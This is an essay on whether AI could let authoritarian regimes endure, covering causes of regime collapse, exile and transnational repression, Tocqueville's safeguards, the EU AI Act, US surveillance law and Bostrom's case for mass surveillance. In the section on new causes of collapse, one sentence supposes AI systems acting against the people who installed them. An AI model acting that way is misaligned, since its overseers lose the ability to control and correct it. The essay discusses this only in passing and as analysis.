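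The scheme also requires people to build an AI that has the aims they intend and then give up the power to change it. A ruler might want this for the time after his death, but his likely successors would not, because an heir who can't alter the system would have little power. The ruling circle would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project or keep a password that lets them change the AI. If they did, the regime would probably survive, but its aims could change at the next succession, as China's did.

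Regimes already survive most leaders' deaths without AI, but repression often eases after a long-serving leader departs, and successors seldom target exactly the same people. If an AI system could keep enforcing a leader's wishes after he was gone, its main effect would be to limit that easing.

### Which causes of collapse AI would remove

Besides succession crises, splits within the ruling group have ended many military regimes. AI could reduce this danger by letting a leader govern with fewer people and watch them more closely. But the leader would depend more on the people who maintain the AI, so a quarrel among a few engineers could become as dangerous as a split among the generals.

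Revolts have become more important since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that they removed 24% of leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, while coups removed 10%. They also found that such leaders usually fell when senior figures had deserted them and the opposition had some room to organise. In Burkina Faso, several loyalists of President Blaise Compaoré left him in 2010, and one founded what became the largest opposition party. Compaoré resigned during mass protests in 2014. AI surveillance could make organising much harder and help a ruler find the soldiers and officials likely to desert him. It would be less useful against an open split like the one in Burkina Faso, where everyone already knew who had left.

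AI is less likely to remove the danger of war. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia after four. Better weapons protect a regime only if its rivals don't have them too. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that one state gets so far ahead in AI that it can conquer or threaten all the others. Without such a lead, a regime that had crushed all opposition at home could still lose a war, and AI might make wars more frequent or harder to predict.

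Economic failure is harder to judge. A government with productive AI might be able to pay its police and supporters even if most citizens were poor. It might also escape part of Caplan's dilemma, because AI could do the research that the Soviet Union needed well-informed and often independent-minded physicists to do. But a regime could still waste its wealth or lose access to the foreign chips and machines its AI depends on, and bad information would make such mistakes more likely.

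Gorbachev's reforms show how much damage loss of belief can do, because the Soviet regime collapsed within seven years of his coming to power. An AI with fixed aims would not become disillusioned in this way, but a regime that relied on it could fail because it couldn't adapt. If China's rulers had left economic policy to a faithful copy of Mao, they might have kept collective farming and lost power as a result. Rulers need to adapt to stay in power but must limit how far they adapt if they want to preserve their aims, and AI can't fully remove this conflict.

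AI could also create new causes of collapse. It might put loyal officials out of work, make the head of an AI company richer than the ruler, or help protesters share information faster than censors can respond. The systems themselves might act against the people who installed them. These dangers may be temporary, since a regime that survived long enough could learn to manage them.

### Flight

A regime can't control people who escape it, even if it lasts for centuries. The English historian Edward Gibbon thought the ease of escape was a great advantage of modern Europe over Rome. In the third chapter of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), he wrote that a modern tyrant's enemy could easily cross a border and find safety, a new career and the freedom to complain. The tyrant also had to consider the example of other kings and the threat of his enemies. Under the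 emperors, the Roman world became "a safe and dreary prison" for anyone they hated. A fugitive who looked beyond it would find only oceans, deserts, hostile peoples and dependent kings who would gladly hand him over to please Rome.

Gibbon mentions a Roman knight who tried to escape to the Parthian Empire during the reign of Tiberius. The authorities caught him near Sicily, but the emperor saw so little danger in the attempt that he didn't bother to punish him.

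The Roman Empire was much harder for senators to escape than for obscure people. Officials could recognise a famous exile, but a farmer who owed taxes could move to a district where nobody knew him. Bishop Cyprian also hid from Decius's persecution. Many people could hide inside the empire because Rome couldn't identify them. A modern state that links faces, phones and payments can find such people, so those who want to escape it increasingly have to leave the country.

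Today's exiles have many countries to choose from, but rulers can reach them more easily than in Gibbon's Europe. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks by 48 governments on exiles and members of diasporas between 2014 and 2024. The count includes killings, kidnappings, detentions and unlawful deportations, but not threats or spying, which are probably far more common. Host governments often help with the detentions and deportations, much as Gibbon's dependent kings did.

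Governments already pursue dissidents who have fled abroad, and technology helps them. In 2018 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported that someone had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with the spyware Pegasus. He had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul that October. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of Nathan Law, who had received asylum in Britain, and questioned his relatives in Hong Kong. AI could let a government follow thousands of less prominent exiles by reading their posts, recognising them in photographs of protests and finding relatives to threaten.

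Refuge abroad still protects people. Nathan Law continues to publish criticism that would put him in prison at home. An exile's home government can watch him in London, but it can't cut off his pension, close his school or make him attend its parades. It can frighten him into silence about politics more easily than it can change how he lives.

Emigration also limits a regime by depriving it of people it needs. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, thousands of East Germans escaped through it, and pressure on the regime grew quickly. AI could help a government identify people who are planning to leave. But if AI also did most of their work, the government might not care whether they left. Dissidents could then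 leave more easily, but their departure would no longer give the government a reason to treat the remaining citizens better.

A world government would also leave people with no other country to flee to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". Ordinary cooperation between states could have a milder version of the same effect. If most countries used the same systems to check identity and shared their lists of suspects, someone who left one country might face the same refusal in the next. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that strong international institutions may still be needed to prevent catastrophes, including some caused by AI, and does not claim to know how to weigh the two dangers.

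### Long-lasting and permanent rule

Estimates of the chance that permanent or nearly permanent totalitarianism will arise are low. 80,000 Hours puts it below 1% over roughly the next century. On Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. If that risk is spread evenly over the first thousand years, it is about 0.5% per century, which is consistent with the 80,000 Hours estimate.

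Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, since no government has ever had AI that could replace its officials, and nobody can check a thousand-year forecast. Records from 1946 onwards can't supply that evidence, and are mainly useful for showing how much would have to change.

Suppose a regime faces six independent causes of collapse, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year. It has an even chance of lasting about 11 years. If AI removes five of the causes, that rises to 69 years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a total risk of only about 1 in 1,400 per year. Even monarchies, the most durable autocracies in Geddes and colleagues' data, collapsed at a rate of about 1 in 50 per year. AI could therefore make a regime last a lifetime by removing most causes of collapse, but to last for millennia, a regime would have to remove nearly all of them, including rival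 states.

The yearly risk might fall sharply if AI produces several new ways of making institutions last in quick succession. This could happen after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that one begins within ten years at more than one in three. If several undying institutions had conflicting values, they might divide the world and leave each other alone, and people could perhaps still flee from one to another. They might instead fight until one of them won.

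Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated the Earth might not rule forever, because it would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. The objection is fair, but it would not help anyone living under that power before then.

A regime can also make people more alike without lasting for millennia. Rome's conversion to Christianity took about two centuries, but a modern state with schools in every village can work faster. If such a state kept a minority language out of schools and public life for sixty years, and parents stopped speaking it to their children, few fluent speakers might be left to teach it when the regime fell.

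## Institutions that protect individuals from the state

If a language dies out under a regime, the regime's fall comes too late to save it. Law and organised groups can protect people earlier, while a government is still gaining power. Tocqueville ended his account of administrative despotism by proposing several such protections. He meant them to stop the government from abusing its strength without weakening it, because he thought a democratic people needed an active and powerful government.

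### Tocqueville's remedies

Tocqueville wanted elected bodies of ordinary citizens, like those in American counties, to take over the part of the administration that kings had once left to nobles. The central government doesn't choose an elected official, so he can be at least as independent of it as a hereditary one.

AI makes it easier for a ministry to bypass local bodies, but they can still refuse to take part in surveillance. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. In 2025 Montana became the first American state to restrict its agencies' purchases of sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. But the Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had got around the city's ban by asking other forces to run searches for them.

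Tocqueville compared associations to powerful nobles, since a government can't quietly get rid of either. An association that defends its own rights also protects people who don't belong to it. Unions, churches and digital rights groups do this today, but their members sometimes need secrecy. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because its members had good reason to fear reprisals. A government with access to phone location data wouldn't need a membership list, since AI could work out who attends the meetings.

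The press matters most to people who have no association to defend them. Tocqueville thought an isolated citizen could only appeal to the whole nation, or to the rest of humanity if the nation ignored him. Almost anyone can now publish such an appeal, and AI can help write it. But readers have no more time than before, so each appeal may get less attention.

A government can also use its records against people who complain. In 2017 Andie Fox wrote in a newspaper about how Australia's welfare agency had pursued her for a debt under the Robodebt scheme. The agency responded by giving a journalist details from her file. Other people affected by the scheme compared their cases on a volunteer website called #NotMyDebt, which served as both an association and a newspaper.

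Tocqueville valued courts because they have to hear even the humblest person who brings a complaint. Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt is an example. But courts act only when someone brings a case, so they are of little use to a person who doesn't know what the government has done to her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone whom an AI system has marked as suspicious may have the same problem if all she notices is that her visa is taking a long time.

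The last remedy is respect for legal forms, meaning procedures such as warrants, notices and waiting periods. Tocqueville observed that democratic peoples despise forms because they cause delay. He thought this delay made them useful, because it slows the strong and gives the weak time to look around.

Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a US agency that finds a discrepancy by matching its records with another agency's generally has to verify it and notify the person before cutting her benefits. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, became a disaster after the government dropped a similar check.

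Warrant requirements protect people partly because applications take time to write, and AI could remove that delay. A police officer who needs an afternoon to write an application won't write one for each of 5,000 protesters. If AI drafts each one in a minute, he might, and the judge would have to fall far behind or approve applications she hasn't read. Warrants would then protect people only if the law limited how many the police could request or gave the courts enough judges to read them.

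### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have to judge each case on its facts. The table summarises the parts of Article 5 that matter most for control by the state.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it leaves open |
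|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life | Scores that affect people proportionately and in a related context |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping officers to assess a person whom verifiable facts already link to a crime |
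| Face databases | Gathering faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection |
| Biometric sorting | Inferring an individual's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as her face | Labelling biometric data that the police or others acquired lawfully |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Most uses | Looking for missing people and certain victims, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

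The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain.

Even for the permitted purposes, police can use live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete everything. These requirements are a fairly strict example of what Tocqueville called forms.

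The bans are narrower than they sound. A police force may be able to avoid the ban on predicting crime by adding some other fact to the profile, because the Act forbids only predictions based solely on profiling or personality. The ban on live recognition doesn't cover searches of recorded video, so police could still identify the same protesters the next morning.

Such searches belong to the Act's "high-risk" category, which allows a system but requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, recruitment and credit scoring.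 The same date applies to systems that decide who receives public benefits, so the rules most likely to prevent another Dutch childcare scandal are not yet in force.

The amendment left the existing bans intact and added two, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time to fix them.

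The largest gap in the EU AI Act is its Article 2 exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. A government could therefore give an intelligence agency a system that its ordinary police may not use. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law and that other laws may limit it. The boundary between national security and ordinary public security is also unclear, which could help either a government or a person suing it.

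*Automating Authority*, a report by the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, lists further gaps in the Act, which leaves room for mass biometric surveillance and emotion recognition in immigration and border control. The Act also exempts the EU's own large databases until 2030 and lets companies assess for themselves whether some of their systems are high-risk. Studies for EU institutions have also suggested using AI to monitor how successfully individual migrants are integrating, though Statewatch doesn't think anyone is doing this yet. If a government did, it would be measuring how closely people resemble their neighbours, and their residence permits might depend on the result.

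### What American law leaves open

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the limits on its government come mainly from the Constitution and older privacy laws. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened one of these limits in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a man's location history from Google. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) explains that the court treated obtaining the data as a search, even though the data covered only a limited time and was held by a company. The police therefore needed a valid warrant. They had a warrant covering phones near the crime, but the law firm Paul Weiss notes that the court left lower courts to decide whether it was specific enough.

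*Chatrie* concerned data that police demanded, so it doesn't settle whether they may buy the same data without a warrant. According to a senator's statement in the Congressional Record (2026) for 16 April, the FBI's director had recently confirmed the bureau's purchases of Americans' location data. Two bipartisan bills would end such purchases. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Sen. Wyden's office, 2026) would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from data brokers, the companies that collect and resell it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the rival SAFE Act would also close the loophole that allows these purchases. Neither bill had become law by early December.

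Separate rules apply when the government merges data it already holds. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops an agency from disclosing a person's records without her consent, even to another agency. But it has a dozen or so exceptions, including one for "routine uses" that the agency itself announces in an official notice. A 1988 law on matching records regulates how agencies match them more than whether they may, and it exempts some law enforcement and intelligence work. Partly because of these limits in the law, disputes over tax and health records in 2025 went to court, with different results for different databases.

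Congress is also arguing about Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search for it later without a warrant. By its own figures, the FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The drop since 2022 shows that approval can be made much stricter without shutting the programme down. However, an AI agent could make more searches in a day than the FBI made in 2022, so the country would rely heavily on approval rules that the FBI applies to itself.

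Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. A court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law allows that approval to run its full term. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that it will end on 17 March 2027. Intelligence officials warn that further delay in renewing the law would endanger lives, and the government has said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme.

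Supporters want to renew the warrantless spying programme through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) notes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if Congress waited. In November, more than 25 civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the plan would avoid a proper debate and vote. A separate vote is the kind of formality Tocqueville defended, since it gives opponents time to find out what is in the bill.

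A warrant rule would protect only Americans. A German whose emails pass through an American company would gain nothing from it, and the AI Act doesn't bind American intelligence agencies either.

### Strong states and strong societies

Rules like these do harm if they leave a state unable to protect anyone. Bullock and colleagues took their contrast between a despotic and an absent Leviathan from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and resist. In their account, people are free only in the corridor between a state so much stronger than society that it crushes them and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

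The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can favour either one. A country stays in the corridor only if both grow in power together. Industrialisation gave governments more money and better weapons, but it also brought workers together in factories, where they could organise. Democratic governments responded with social insurance and collective bargaining. AI would strengthen the state in a similar way, but it might scatter or replace workers.

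Where no state protects people from their kin and neighbours, custom limits their freedom to be different. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "cage of norms". Among the Tiv of Nigeria, accusations of witchcraft brought down anyone who became too powerful. A woman who wants to leave a strict sect may need police who will come when she calls and a court that will enforce her right to her own wages.

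A weak state could also leave people exposed to new kinds of private power. An employer could use AI to read everything its staff write, and a criminal could use it to defraud thousands of pensioners at once. A government that had given up AI entirely might be unable to stop either. The AI Act addresses this by binding private users as well, but this works only if regulators have the staff and tools to catch those who break the rules.

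The theory is little help in deciding how much power is enough. Acemoglu and Robinson can explain afterwards why a country left the corridor, but nobody can measure how close a country is to leaving it, so a minister who wants more surveillance and an activist who wants less can both claim to be restoring the balance.

### Surveillance to prevent a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest case for a state that can watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asked what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had been easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and no government could have stopped them all. Nuclear bombs actually need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom argued that this was luck, and that some future discovery might let many people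 cause mass destruction.

His argument has three steps:

1. Continued research may eventually produce a technology that lets a small group devastate civilisation.
2. Some people will use it unless somebody stops them beforehand.
3. Only very extensive surveillance and policing could reliably stop them, along with some way to make every country take part.

To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He considered the danger one reason for more surveillance, but said other reasons might outweigh it, and he didn't recommend building the system now. He also warned that even preparing it would create a risk that someone would switch it on for other purposes.

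One reply is that preventing the catastrophe this way could be as bad as the catastrophe itself. A system that could stop anyone on Earth from building a bomb could also stop anyone from organising against its operators, and nobody could escape it. Bostrom's case then depends on whether permanent tyranny is less likely than the catastrophe, or less bad, and there is little evidence about how likely either is.

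Governments could also control dangerous materials instead of people. They already guard uranium, and they could require companies that make synthetic DNA to check every order for dangerous viruses. This is much less intrusive and is the better policy wherever a weapon needs something rare. It wouldn't work against Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, which needs nothing rare.

Detection would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people were trying to build such a weapon, and a detector caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 800,000 innocent people and miss 40 builders, each of whom could destroy a city. A dictator, by contrast, could probably survive missing 5% of his opponents. Cameras that watched people's hands might do better, because assembling a bomb is easier to recognise than disloyalty.

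The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested that AI could make surveillance less invasive. A bomb-sniffing dog can detect explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is in it. An AI system might search a laboratory or a phone in a similar way, raising an alarm if it finds a listed danger and deleting everything else. This would protect private information, such as the owner's religion and personal letters, far better than a human search. But whoever controls the software could, unlike a dog's handler, add heresy to the list with an update. People would need a way to check what the system was looking for, and a court with the power to stop it.

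### Whether AI can strengthen citizens

AI could also help people use the protections that Tocqueville described. Many can't use them now. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

By 2016, a simple chatbot called DoNotPay had helped drivers overturn 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York. The company later advertised it as a "robot lawyer", and in 2024 agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. Newer models can do more. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, won her appeal in an eviction case after preparing it with ChatGPT and another AI tool. But courts have punished people for citing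 cases that a chatbot invented. We can't tell from one tenant's win how often AI helps, but someone without a lawyer may reasonably prefer imperfect advice to none.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes evidence that AI can help voters and watchdogs. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who investigated political questions with AI became better at telling true claims from false ones. They gained about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so the AI may mainly have saved them effort. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Rosie can do this only because the parliament makes the claims public, and software cannot check spending that a government keeps secret.

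AI might also make organising easier. Bullock and colleagues think agents could find people with a common interest, negotiate between them and help them keep their promises. If 500 people had given their Robodebt letters and payslips to one AI system, for example, it could have detected within minutes that the agency had averaged everyone's income, which each of them would have struggled to work out alone. They would still have needed a court to cancel the debts.

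Equal access to AI would help citizens most in disputes that a neutral judge decides on the strength of the arguments. A tenant and her landlord, or a claimant and a welfare agency, could come to court with equally good AI. The agency might regain an advantage because it could afford to run a better model for longer, but beyond some point, more preparation adds little to a strong case.

Individuals' own use of surveillance technology would do less to offset the state's advantages in data and force than some earlier technologies did. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, an essay by the former central banker Paul Tucker, points out that earlier technologies often made resistance easier, including firearms and the large shields that gave Greek infantrymen a say in their cities. Total surveillance is different because someone has to bring together information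 about everybody, and whoever controls the police is best placed to do that. Tucker thinks the most a person could do is film all her dealings with others, as some cyclists do. If her film showed an officer hitting her, she would still need the state's courts to punish him.

Using an AI assistant to challenge the government can also expose a person. Most AI assistants run on a company's computers and need the readable text of a question to answer it. If the company keeps the conversation, a court can order it to hand over everything the person asked about how to fight the government. By contrast, when an American grand jury demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only when the account was created and when it last connected, because it had kept nothing else.
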